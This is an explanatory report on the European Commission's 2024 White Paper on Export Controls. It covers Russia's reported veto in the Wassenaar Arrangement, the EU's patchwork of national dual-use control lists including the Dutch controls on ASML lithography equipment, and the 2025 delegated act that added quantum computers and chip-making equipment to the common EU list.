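# The European Commission's 2024 White Paper on Export Controls

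## What the White Paper is and why the Commission wrote it

The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* is a fourteen-page discussion document on how the European Union controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. Examples include advanced electronics, toxins, missile technology and nuclear components. The Commission, which is the EU's executive and proposes its laws, published the paper on 24 January 2024 as COM(2024) 25. The Commission argued that the common EU system depends on international bodies in which Russia holds a veto, and that governments inside and outside the EU had begun to write their own controls instead.

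A White Paper has no legal force, so the 2024 paper placed no new obligations on exporters. The EU describes White Papers on EUR-Lex, its official law portal, as proposals for action in a specific area, meant to start a debate with the public, stakeholders, the European Parliament and the Council (where the member states' ministers sit) and to arrive at a political consensus.

The Commission adopted the White Paper on the same day as four other initiatives and introduced all five in a covering communication, *Advancing European economic security* (2024). The others were a bill to revise the EU's rules on screening foreign investment, a proposed Council recommendation on research security, and White Papers on outbound investment and on support for research with dual-use potential. The package followed from the European Economic Security Strategy of June 2023, in which the Commission and the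 EU's foreign policy chief had called for faster and more coordinated action on dual-use exports. The Commission proposed legislation on investment screening but only opened a debate on export controls. It was also cautious in that day's press release, *Commission proposes new initiatives to strengthen economic security* (2024), where it promised "full respect" for the existing international bodies and for the member states' prerogatives.

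### How an item comes under control

Most EU controls begin outside the EU, in export control regimes. These are informal groups of supplier states that agree by consensus which items their members will control. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a survey by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the four main regimes as they stood at the end of 2023.

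| Regime | Founded | Covers | Participants | Russia a member? | The EU's own seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | 43 | No | Member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Yes | None |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear materials and technology | 48 | Yes | Observer |
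| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items, including chips and chip-making equipment | 42 | Yes | None |

The Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for the White Paper because its dual-use list covers more than 1,000 items, including electronics, computers and lasers. The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* explains that an Experts Group works through the technical details of the lists and prepares recommendations. The Plenary, made up of all participating states, then decides, normally each December.

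A regime's decisions bind its members politically but not legally. In June 2023, for example, the Australia Group agreed to add dipropylamine to its list of chemical weapons precursors, but that agreement alone placed no legal duty on EU chemical companies. Once the Commission copies the new entry into Annex I, the common list in Regulation (EU) 2021/821 (the Dual-Use Regulation), anyone who exports the item from any member state needs a licence.

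National authorities decide who gets an export licence. Bromley and Maletta write in *Developments in the European Union's dual-use and arms trade controls*, a companion SIPRI survey, that the Dual-Use Regulation applies directly in every member state, though member states implement and enforce it through their own control systems. The items listed in Annex I therefore need a licence throughout the EU, but French and Polish authorities could decide the same application differently.

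Because each regime acts by consensus, any member can veto a change to its lists, mandate or membership. Even if all 27 EU governments want an item controlled, one member's refusal in the Wassenaar Arrangement keeps it off that regime's list and so out of the ordinary update of Annex I. The Commission wrote in the White Paper that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas such as cyber-surveillance, where nobody had yet used the power. This slightly overstates the difficulty. Parliament and the Council can always amend Annex I by ordinary legislation, as the Commission acknowledged later in the paper, but that route is slow.

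### The reported blockage

Russia kept its seat in three of the four export control regimes after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The European Commission qualified its claim that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, with the words "it is reported". Its footnotes cite outside experts for this claim, probably because Wassenaar members keep their deliberations strictly confidential, so there is no public record to cite.

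The main source is Kevin Wolf, a US trade lawyer who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama. In *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls, and Other Economic Tools*, Wolf (2023) told a Senate committee that Russia "appears to be blocking" most allied efforts to update the Wassenaar lists. He inferred this from how few changes members had agreed in 2022, and he was urging the committee to back a new, fifth regime. Bromley and Maletta record firmer evidence from December 2023, when the US government stated that Wassenaar would have adopted its proposal on quantum computers if Russia had not vetoed it. The US government is a party to the dispute, but it also took part in the discussions.

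There were other obstacles besides Russia. Members had failed for several years to agree on the technical definitions for a control on quantum computers. Since 2014 they had also been discussing 3D-printing equipment that can produce explosives and propellants, without result, partly because the technology changes so fast that any threshold may soon be obsolete. Wolf also called the regime process notoriously slow even in the best of times.

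The lists also kept changing. In 2022 Wassenaar added controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of motor for submarine propulsion, and in 2023 on equipment for producing certain electronic components. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) refers to a further Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024. The political damage was clearer. Brockmann and Héau found that Russia had prevented agreement on future chairs and plenary statements, while technical work continued and every regime made at least small updates. "Blockage" is therefore a strong word for what looks like a selective veto on some of the technologies that Western governments cared about most.

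In the memorandum to its 2025 update of Annex I, the European Commission (2025) dropped its earlier hedge and attributed the small number of regime decisions to "the behaviour of Russia following its war of aggression against Ukraine". The United States and its allies had already been examining a "Wassenaar minus one" to work around Russia, the trade publication WorldECR reported in *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Since membership also depends on consensus, Russia can veto its own expulsion, so such a coalition would have to operate alongside the formal body.

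### Controls outside the regimes

Meanwhile, large economies had started to act alone. On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed controls on advanced computing chips, related software and the equipment for making advanced semiconductors. It tightened them on 17 October 2023. China responded to the original controls in December 2022 by opening a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) with a request for consultations. Japan adopted controls on chip-making items on 23 May 2023. Also in 2023, China introduced its own controls on products containing gallium and germanium, on advanced drones and on graphite.

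The European Commission was concerned that some such measures apply beyond the borders of the state that adopts them. They could then limit what a European firm may sell, even where the technology is commercially available and no regime has listed it. The Commission also suggested that the blockage had pushed some regime members to act individually.

That is only part of the explanation. According to Wolf, the regimes' mandates require the reasons for listing an item to be neutral as to country and company, and do not allow for considerations of economic or strategic competition. The US chip controls were aimed at China, so even without Russia, Wassenaar could hardly have adopted them in that form without a new mandate. The Japanese controls, and the Dutch ones on chip-making equipment that followed in June 2023, fit the Commission's account better, because both governments emphasised that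 their rules apply to all exports regardless of destination. The Dutch trade minister had intended to propose the equipment controls in Wassenaar, but thought that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block them.

### The missing common voice

The EU adopts what the regimes decide, but it is not a member of most of them. Its member states take part instead, and they do not coordinate beforehand to agree a common position. Some member states are also outside some of the regimes. In January 2024 Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia were outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Cyprus was also outside Wassenaar. These governments must apply every entry that reaches Annex I, including entries on which they had no say. Estonia, Latvia and (from 2023) Cyprus were official adherents of the missile regime. Adherents are briefed on list changes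 but do not take part in deciding them.

The European Commission gave more weight to outside pressure. Allies may ask a member state with a rare technology to adopt controls they designed around their own security interests, while the countries targeted by those controls threaten retaliation. The Commission argued that joint action would back that member state with the economic weight of the single market and tie any control to a European assessment of the risk. The Netherlands was the obvious case because it is home to ASML, the largest maker of equipment for producing advanced chips, and the United States had spent years pressing foreign governments and companies to align with its restrictions on China.

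Yet the Dutch government, which had the most direct experience of this pressure, did not ask Brussels to represent it. In the *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole*, the government's formal assessment of the White Paper, ministers welcomed closer coordination on condition that it respected national competence and the existing representation in the regimes. A common voice would also do little about the veto, because a single government could still block a position shared by all twenty-seven member states.

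### Trade policy or national security

The complaint stems from an old dispute over powers. The EU has exclusive power over trade policy towards the rest of the world, while member states are responsible for national security. An export control is a trade restriction that a government adopts for security reasons, so both the EU and the member states can claim authority over it.

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). A German firm had an order to supply a vacuum-induction oven to Libya, but the German authorities refused a licence because they feared the oven would be used in Libya's missile programme. A Frankfurt court asked whether a trade measure with foreign policy aims still counts as trade policy, and the Court of Justice ruled that it does. A member state cannot exclude a measure from the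 common commercial policy by pointing to its security purpose, and it may restrict exports only where Community law (now EU law) specifically authorises it to.

The judges then found that authorisation in the general export regulation of 1969, which allowed national restrictions on grounds of public security. They read public security as covering external security and held that it could extend to a serious disturbance of foreign relations. Community law therefore did not prevent Germany from requiring the licence.

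The European Commission cited Werner in a footnote, together with Leifer, a judgment of the same day on dual-use goods, but only for the point that such controls are trade policy. The ruling also let governments act for their own security, which matters just as much in practice. They do so under a permission granted by EU law, which suggests that the EU's legislature could change it. The EU built the same compromise into its 2000 regulation on dual-use exports, under which national authorities decide on licences within the common commercial policy.

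Because of this division, the Commission would have to defend a member state's controls if a third country challenged them at the WTO, whether or not that state had consulted it. The Commission asked whether the EU needed a new legal power to introduce common controls faster than ordinary legislation allows, but did not propose one. The Dutch government said it would hold the Commission to the 2023 strategy's assurance that no powers would be transferred. It thought the Dual-Use Regulation still left enough room to act.

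### The argument from the Russia sanctions

The European Commission cited the EU's sanctions on Russia as proof that the EU could do better. Immediately after the invasion, the EU had expanded its bans on exporting dual-use and other sensitive items to Russia, in all member states at once. The sanctions regulation is technically close to ordinary export control. Its item list is structured similarly to Annex I, and it borrows the Dual-Use Regulation's procedures. National authorities also began to share more information, including on the exports to Russia that they had authorised, not just those they had refused. The Commission conceded that the two instruments differ in legal basis, objectives and decision-making rules, but concluded that export controls work if the EU introduces them quickly, uniformly and together with its partners.

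The Dutch government thought the parallel between sanctions and export controls went too far. Sanctions are meant to discourage particular behaviour, so they target one or a few actors. Export controls are country-neutral, and the licence requirement is an extra safeguard that a sensitive item will have a safe end use wherever it goes. The Dutch ministers also denied that speed is a goal in itself. Confidential technical talks in the export control regimes take time, and the ministers did not want EU coordination to become a tool for emergency repairs.

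The regimes are country-neutral in principle, but past controls have not always been. The German list entries behind the Werner case applied only where the buyer or the destination was Libya. The Dutch objection about speed is a good one, however, and Wolf's testimony supports it. More than 30 countries imposed matching controls on Russia from March 2022, but generally under their sanctions laws, because their export control laws were too limited. This shows how fast governments can move against a named aggressor, but it is weaker evidence that they could agree as quickly on, for example, a performance threshold for quantum computers sold to anyone.

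### The four proposals

The Commission proposed to add to Annex I the items that member states had supported in the regimes but that Russia or another member had blocked. It suggested a forum in which senior officials from the Commission and the member states would discuss export controls and prepare common positions. It announced a recommendation that governments notify one another and the Commission before adopting a national control list, which covers items outside Annex I that one member state controls under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation. Finally, it planned to bring the regulation's evaluation forward from 2026–2028 to the first quarter of 2025.

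## National control lists and the Dutch controls on chip-making equipment

National control lists are based on Articles 9 and 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation. Member states could control items outside Annex I before 2021, but the regulation added a way for other member states to copy such a control, so that the EU could react quickly to a new technology without waiting for an export control regime to act. The most consequential national control is the Dutch one on machines that print advanced computer chips.

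### How one state's list can spread

If Spain wants to control a quantum computer that Annex I does not cover, Article 9 allows it to require an export licence or prohibit the export on grounds of public security (including the prevention of terrorism) or human rights. Spain then notifies the Commission and the other member states of its list, and the Commission publishes it in the Compilation, its collection of national control lists in the EU's Official Journal.

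After publication, an exporter in Portugal needs a Portuguese licence under Article 10 only if the Portuguese authorities inform it that the buyer may intend the item for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The authorities can choose whether to do this. They must tell the Commission and the other member states if they refuse a licence, but not if they grant one or never apply the control.

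The Commission also publishes an information note on all kinds of national export control measures, but the White Paper explains that this note has no particular legal effect in other member states. Member states can rely on Article 10 only for controls published in the Compilation.

The first Compilation appeared on 20 October 2023. According to *EU compiling national export controls lists*, a report in the trade newsletter WTTL, it contained the Dutch controls on chip-making machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and other emerging technologies. The Commission revised the Compilation on 27 September 2024 and published a new one in July 2026.

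### Why the machines matter for AI chips

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. With finer patterns, a chip can fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy for each operation. AI chips depend on both, because training and running a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations in parallel.

The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, where *k* depends on the process and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The immersion version has a film of water between the lens and the wafer,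 which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35.

Annex I already covered EUV machines in 2023 because it listed lithography equipment with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. It also listed equipment able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated as *k* times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, with *k* fixed at 0.35. For an immersion machine this gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so these machines fell just outside the list.

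Chipmakers can, however, use the same machine to produce patterns much finer than 50 nanometres by exposing one layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips this way, without EUV. The method is slower and more expensive, and it works only if the machine aligns each exposure very precisely with the last. This alignment accuracy, called overlay, therefore became the natural basis for a new control threshold.

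### The Dutch regulation and its extensions

On 8 March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch minister for foreign trade, wrote to parliament that the government would introduce national controls on advanced chip-making equipment, including the most advanced immersion machines. She wanted to keep Dutch technology out of undesirable military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies and to preserve the Netherlands' technological lead. The letter did not mention China or ASML by name.

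The Dutch government adopted the regulation on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It covered immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, which in ASML's range meant the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later models. It also covered certain machines that deposit thin layers of material on a wafer, the protective membranes used in EUV lithography, and related software and technology. The regulation requires a licence rather than banning sales, so its effect depends on how Dutch officials decide each application.

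In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, bound for advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML then needed American permission to ship some machines built in the Netherlands. From 7 September 2024 the Dutch government required its own licence for both models, and ASML could apply to it instead of to the American government. From 1 April 2025 the Dutch controls also covered certain measuring and inspection equipment, which chipmakers use to find defects during production.

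The foreign ministry's annual report, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken), records that the government also adopted a separate regulation on 11 October 2024 for other new and sensitive technologies. By July 2026, the Dutch entry in the Compilation covered lithography, deposition, etching and metrology (measuring) equipment and related software and technology, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* by the sanctions barrister Lester (2026).

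### American pressure

It is unclear how much of this the Dutch government would have done unprompted. The Commission wrote only that the 2023 controls reflected rapid advances in semiconductor technology and "involved discussions with international partners". American officials had been lobbying the Netherlands since at least 2019, when the Dutch government let a licence to export an EUV machine to China lapse. The 2024 extension brought Dutch rules into line with American ones but also returned the licensing decision to the Dutch authorities.

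In 2026 the Dutch and US governments clashed openly over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. The bill would push allies to align their controls on chip-making equipment with American rules or face US restrictions. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* that it would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. The ban would include machines whose sale the Dutch authorities had approved.

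Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current Dutch trade minister, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June. It was the second trip there by cabinet members over the bill in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). The Dutch government evidently accepts coordination with Washington on chips but objects to Congress deciding what ASML may sell.

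By November the Dutch government was objecting more strongly. It formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the government told Politico it was unacceptable between partners for the bill to apply to ASML's sales to China. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill passed. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

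The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress is due to take up in December. Sjoerdsma said that the bill was not certain to pass, but that the cabinet was preparing for it and working closely with Brussels because it would affect the whole EU. The dispute supports the White Paper's argument that a single member state with a rare technology is exposed to outside pressure. The cabinet's work with Brussels suggests that it wants allies, but not necessarily that it now wants the Commission to decide on Dutch controls.

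### What the other lists cover

Other governments have used Article 9 for different purposes. Spain published its list on 31 May 2023, citing public security. In July 2026 the Spanish entry in the Compilation included quantum computers, chip-making equipment, 3D printers for explosives and propellants, and surveillance systems. Finland consulted on its measures in November 2023 and later put them into law. Its entry covers high-performance chips such as GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, along with related computers and technology.

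Lithuania's measure of 28 June 2023 prohibited exports of a long list of goods through its road crossings to non-EU countries, to limit the capacity of foreign states to wage war in Ukraine. The list defines goods by customs code and includes ball bearings, lathes, telephones and lorries. The measure has little to do with emerging technology and is closer to a sanction than to a control that sets technical thresholds for sensitive machines.

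The fullest official record of national controls is the Commission's information note of 8 May 2026, *Information on measures adopted by Member States*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Nineteen member states reported additional controls under Article 9, but ten of these described only a legal power to control unlisted items. The other nine have controls on specific goods, and only three of those nine appear in the July 2026 Compilation. The remaining eight member states reported no additional controls.

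| Member state | Examples of items under national control | In the July 2026 Compilation? |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | High-performance chips, related computers and technology | Yes |
| France | Quantum computers, equipment for advanced electronics, some helicopters, tear gas | No |
| Germany | Quantum computers, cryogenic electronics, surveillance systems, some lorries for Iran and North Korea | No |
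| Italy | Piston engines for aircraft, for four destinations | No |
| Latvia | Aircraft parts, night-vision weapon sights, powerful air guns | No |
| Lithuania | Machine tools, chips, bearings and lorries leaving by road | No |
| Netherlands | Chip-making equipment | Yes |
| Spain | Quantum computers, chip-making equipment, surveillance systems, ammonium nitrate | Yes |
| Sweden | Items in an annex to its dual-use ordinance | No |

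The Commission's word "patchwork" is fair, because eighteen member states have no list of specific items and the other nine have lists that cover different items. The lists also differ in the destinations they cover. Germany's entry for quantum computers exempts exports to close partners such as the United States and Japan, while the lists in the Compilation apply to every destination outside the EU unless an entry provides otherwise.

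Yet the nine national lists add less to the EU's controls than their number suggests. Some of the controls, such as Germany's on lorries for North Korea, are narrow foreign policy measures that affect few exporters. According to the Finnish entry, the 2025 update of Annex I superseded most of Finland's list. Denmark withdrew its entire national list in March 2026 and aligned its controls with the EU's (Lester, 2026, *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*).

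The official record is incomplete. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* counts Italy among seven member states with national controls on emerging technologies, but the Italian entry in the May note covers only aircraft engines and their parts. The same note lists four Spanish entries but omits the quantum computers that appear under Spain in the Compilation two months later. An exporter who relied on either publication alone could miss a licence requirement.

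### Why other states may not follow

The Commission found that a government can adopt a national list without consulting anyone beforehand. Under Article 9, other member states may learn of the measure only once it exists, even though it could affect them. They may want to rely on the list, and their companies may supply parts for the controlled product or buy it. A country that objects to the control may also retaliate against several member states or the EU as a whole.

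A government that adopts a national control also does not know whether other member states will follow. By January 2024, most member states were applying the Compilation through catch-all controls, or planned to. These controls are licence requirements for unlisted items, which authorities usually impose by privately notifying a single exporter. This works for a suspicious order that officials already know about, but it is a poor way to control a whole class of goods because the authorities must first identify every company that might sell them.

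The Commission noted that some member states lacked a legal basis for national lists under Article 9, and that others could not publish controls under Article 10 and had to write to exporters individually. Article 10 itself also encourages individual notification, since it makes the licence requirement depend on the authority informing the exporter.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many states apply one another's lists. The May 2026 note has no section on Article 10. According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), governments can notify the Commission of such requirements through the Dual-Use e-System, an internal network for export control authorities. They can also use it to exchange information voluntarily on how they apply both articles, as the Commission recommended in 2025. This may help officials, but companies cannot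 look up which member states apply the Dutch or Spanish list.

In 2024, member states granted individual licences worth €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items", 9% of the value of all individual licences. That category includes both national lists and catch-all controls, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much trade falls under controls outside Annex I.

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, complained about divergent national rules in its response to the White Paper. These rules are most burdensome for companies that export the same product from several member states. Such companies have to check each national list and may also receive a private notice in a state that has published no list.

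### The Spanish exporter

The White Paper illustrates the resulting loophole with a Spanish company whose product is on Spain's national list but not in Annex I. Spain refuses the company a licence to export the product to a country outside the EU. These national controls apply only when goods leave the EU, so the company may sell the product to a customer in another member state. If that state has no matching control, the customer can legally export the product to the country for which Spain refused the licence.

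The Commission calls this "forum shopping". It can defeat the Spanish control and put honest Spanish companies at a disadvantage, because foreign buyers may order from a member state without the control. A government that foresees this may decide not to adopt a control.

The Commission's example leaves out two partial safeguards in EU law. When a member state refuses a licence, it records the refusal in an EU database, and another member state that receives a similar application must consult the state that refused. But if the second state has no control on the item, nobody applies for a licence there, so no consultation takes place.

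Article 11(2) of the Dual-Use Regulation allows a member state to require a licence for a transfer within the EU when the seller or the authorities know that the goods will go on to a destination outside it. In the May 2026 note, thirteen member states, including the Netherlands, reported that they had introduced this control, and Belgium had done so in part. Spain had not, so the Commission's example still applies there. In states that have this control, the loophole is limited to sales where the onward export is unknown or decided later.

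The risk also varies with the product. An ASML lithography machine needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it, so a middleman in another member state could hardly resell one to China unnoticed. Electronic components that pass through distributors are much easier to divert.

### Defending a national control at the WTO

Trade policy is an EU power, so if China challenged the Dutch licence requirement at the WTO as an unlawful export restriction, the Commission would probably have to defend it under the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The Dutch government would hold the evidence about the security risk, and the Commission might have had no part in drafting the measure.

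The EU would also have to act if a third country used economic pressure to make a member state change its controls, or to stop others from following them. Under a 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU can respond with trade measures. The Commission therefore has a good case for being consulted before a member state adopts a national list, but this does not by itself show that the EU should have the final decision.

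### The Dutch case for acting alone

The Dutch government accepted much of this criticism. In written answers to parliament on 8 May 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024), the minister acknowledged the risk of a patchwork of national controls, which could harm fair competition. He agreed that Articles 9 and 10 do not oblige governments to disclose whether or how they adopt another state's controls, and that more openness would make the system work better. The Netherlands had already proposed regular exchanges of information and briefed the other member states on how it designed and introduced its own equipment controls.

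It nevertheless insisted that a member state must be able to impose its own export controls when its national security requires them. The minister also repeated the government's opposition to any transfer of powers, which would almost certainly require amending the Dual-Use Regulation. He saw no support for that among the member states.

The history of the equipment controls lends this position some support. The Netherlands had the machines, the technical knowledge and the intelligence contacts with its allies, and it acted within four months of announcing its plan. Having to win over 26 other governments could have delayed or weakened the measure. But keeping the final say within the EU also meant that the Dutch government faced most of the American pressure alone until the MATCH Act gave it a reason to involve Brussels.

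## Adding items to the common EU list without agreement in Wassenaar

The Commission's first proposal was to add the items blocked in the regimes to Annex I, so that a single EU control would replace some of these national ones. All 27 member states would then control an item from the same day, under a public text in every official EU language.

### Two ways to change Annex I

The White Paper describes two legal routes. The European Commission could propose an amending law, which Parliament and the Council would have to adopt jointly. Or it could adopt a delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes under powers given by an existing EU law and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

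Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation already gives the Commission the power to amend Annex I. The Commission uses it about once a year to incorporate what the export control regimes have agreed. For example, the update described in the European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024) reflected decisions the regimes took in 2023.

| | Amending law | Delegated act under Article 17 |
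|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Parliament and the Council jointly | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months |
| Condition | No link to the regimes needed | Items must reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes |
| Can one government stop it? | No | In practice, yes |
| Speed | Uncertain, possibly years | About six months in 2025, once governments had confirmed their commitments |

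The first route can be slow. The Commission proposed the Dual-Use Regulation in September 2016, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in May 2021. That was a complete rewrite, though, and a short amendment to the list would presumably go faster. The Council votes on trade laws by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population), so no single government could veto an item.

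The Commission preferred the legislative procedure to a delegated act, which it would consider only if member states could confirm in the future that they had taken on the commitments internationally. The governments preferred the delegated act. The Dutch government considered the legislative procedure slow and uncertain in its outcome, and therefore poorly suited to acting quickly. Ministers from all member states took a similar view on 30 May 2024. The Council of the EU's *Conclusies van de Raad over het Witboek over uitvoercontroles* (2024) described an amending law as unsuitable for adding new items temporarily. The governments' preferred route also left each of them with a veto, which may have been part of its appeal.

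### Can a state accept a commitment that the regime never adopted?

Article 17(1) lets the Commission amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes or by ratifying a treaty. This power plainly covers items that Wassenaar has listed, but it is much less clear that it covers items whose listing Russia vetoed.

The narrow reading follows from how the regimes work. They decide by consensus, so a failed proposal creates no commitment for anyone. Even a government that supported the proposal could export the item without breaking a commitment to the regime. The Commission's own recitals to its updates of Annex I also support this reading, because they place decisions on controlled items within the framework of internationally agreed controls.

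The broad reading relies on the wording of Article 17(1), which refers to commitments that member states have accepted, not to items that a regime has adopted. Regime decisions are only politically binding in any case. A government could therefore commit, as a Wassenaar member, to controlling quantum computers even though another member refuses.

The broad reading raises the question of whom the government owes that commitment to. If the 27 EU governments can promise one another to control an item, the words "as members" lose most of their meaning, and Article 17 becomes a general power to list anything they all agree on.

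In its March 2024 assessment, the Dutch government recognised that using Article 17 for items on which the regimes had not reached consensus would depart from normal practice, but it was willing to discuss this because the regimes were in exceptional difficulty. It considered a close link with the existing regimes essential and wanted to examine whether the new use required extra procedural or substantive safeguards.

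In his answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in May, the minister wrote more directly that the broader reading would break with the current interpretation and set a precedent that other countries, including members of the regimes, would notice. The government first wanted a full picture of the consequences, not only the legal ones. He also reported broad willingness among member states to explore the option, provided that they first discussed when it could apply.

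The worry about precedent is reasonable. If the EU acts on a proposal that a regime member has vetoed, that member may have less reason to negotiate over the technical details of the next one. But a veto is also less useful to Russia if it no longer keeps an item off the EU's list.

In its May conclusions, the Council left the question open and asked the Commission to analyse further, with the member states, whether a delegated act under the existing Article 17 could temporarily add new items. The items would have to reflect commitments that member states had accepted within the regimes as members. Ministers said that the analysis would not affect the ordinary use of Article 17, and that they did not necessarily share the White Paper's view of the international system.

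### Industry's case for wider agreement

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industry, argued in its *Contribution to public consultation on white paper on export controls* (2024) that multilateral negotiation in bodies such as Wassenaar helps avoid the pitfalls of unilateral controls. If the EU alone controls a product, a buyer may be able to get it from a supplier outside the EU, so European firms lose the sale without any gain in security.

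DIGITALEUROPE supported consistent controls within the EU but objected to Europe acting alone. It wanted the EU to judge each new control by whether the item is available abroad, whether authorities can enforce the control, how it affects EU competitiveness and how likely other countries are to retaliate. It also wanted the EU to drop controls on technologies that have since become available worldwide, and to coordinate with the United States through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

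Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed the Council's conclusions. He said that a single list would be "much better" than the current system because it would help to close the loophole of exporting through another member state. Export Compliance Daily reported his remarks in *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, although the Council had asked about an existing power rather than a new law.

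This is a good argument for one European list rather than 27 national ones, but it does not address competition from suppliers outside the EU. A better answer to DIGITALEUROPE is that the items come from proposals already negotiated in the regimes. Other governments that supported a proposal are likely to control the item too, though they are not obliged to.

### The first use, in 2025

On 23 May 2025, almost a year after the Council's request, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent the relevant documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which it meets national experts, on 12 June. It adopted the delegated act on 8 September.

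Neither Parliament nor the Council objected to the act during the two-month objection period. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), the Official Journal published it as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003 on 14 November, and it entered into force the next day. Publication came just under six months after the notification but nearly 22 months after the White Paper. Most of the delay therefore came before the governments had confirmed their commitments, so a faster procedure in Brussels would not have removed it.

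The Commission adopted the broad reading of Article 17 with very little explanation. In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), it wrote that its power extends to certain commitments that member states have made as members of Wassenaar but that are not yet on Wassenaar's list. It did not say what the commitments were or to whom the governments had made them.

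The Dutch government wanted a link to the regimes, and the words "not yet" preserve some of it by suggesting that Wassenaar might still adopt the items. But the regulation's articles set no expiry date, even though the Council had asked about adding items temporarily. The memorandum also lacks the kind of assessment of foreign availability or competitiveness that DIGITALEUROPE had requested.

The Commission wrote that the member states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", the new commitments. Cyprus was not a member of Wassenaar in January 2024, so it is hard to see how it could have accepted them as one. The word "also" may allow for a government that accepted them in some other capacity, but the Commission did not explain this.

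The Commission copies decisions of the Missile Technology Control Regime into Annex I, although eight member states were outside that regime in 2024. It has evidently never read Article 17 as requiring every member state to belong to the regime in question. This suggests that Cyprus's absence from Wassenaar is not an obstacle, but it does not resolve the harder question of whether Article 17 covers a commitment that no regime has adopted.

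The Court of Justice could still reject the broad reading, for example if an exporter disputed the need for a licence in a national court and that court referred the question. A government is less likely to bring a challenge, since all 27 accepted the commitments the act relies on.

### What the 2025 update added

Exporters can recognise the new entries by their codes. In an Annex I code such as 4A506, the first digit gives the category (4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, B for production and testing equipment). The next digit normally shows which regime the entry comes from, with 0 for Wassenaar and 1 for the missile regime. The Commission put the items that the regimes had not agreed on into a new "500" series, as Hogan Lovells explain in their client note. The 5 in 4A506, which covers quantum computers, therefore shows that the entry did not come from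 a regime's list.

Quantum computers were also the subject of the proposal that, according to the US government, Russia vetoed in December 2023. The update also covers much of the equipment used with them. Many quantum computers work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, so Annex I now includes cryogenic cooling systems, electronic components designed for such temperatures and probers for testing chips while they are cold. It also includes parametric amplifiers, which strengthen very faint signals while adding little noise.

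The additions for chip-making reach into several stages of production:

- equipment for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, and for epitaxial deposition, which grows crystalline layers on a wafer
- lithography and etching equipment
- masks and reticles for EUV lithography, which carry the circuit pattern, and the pellicles that protect them
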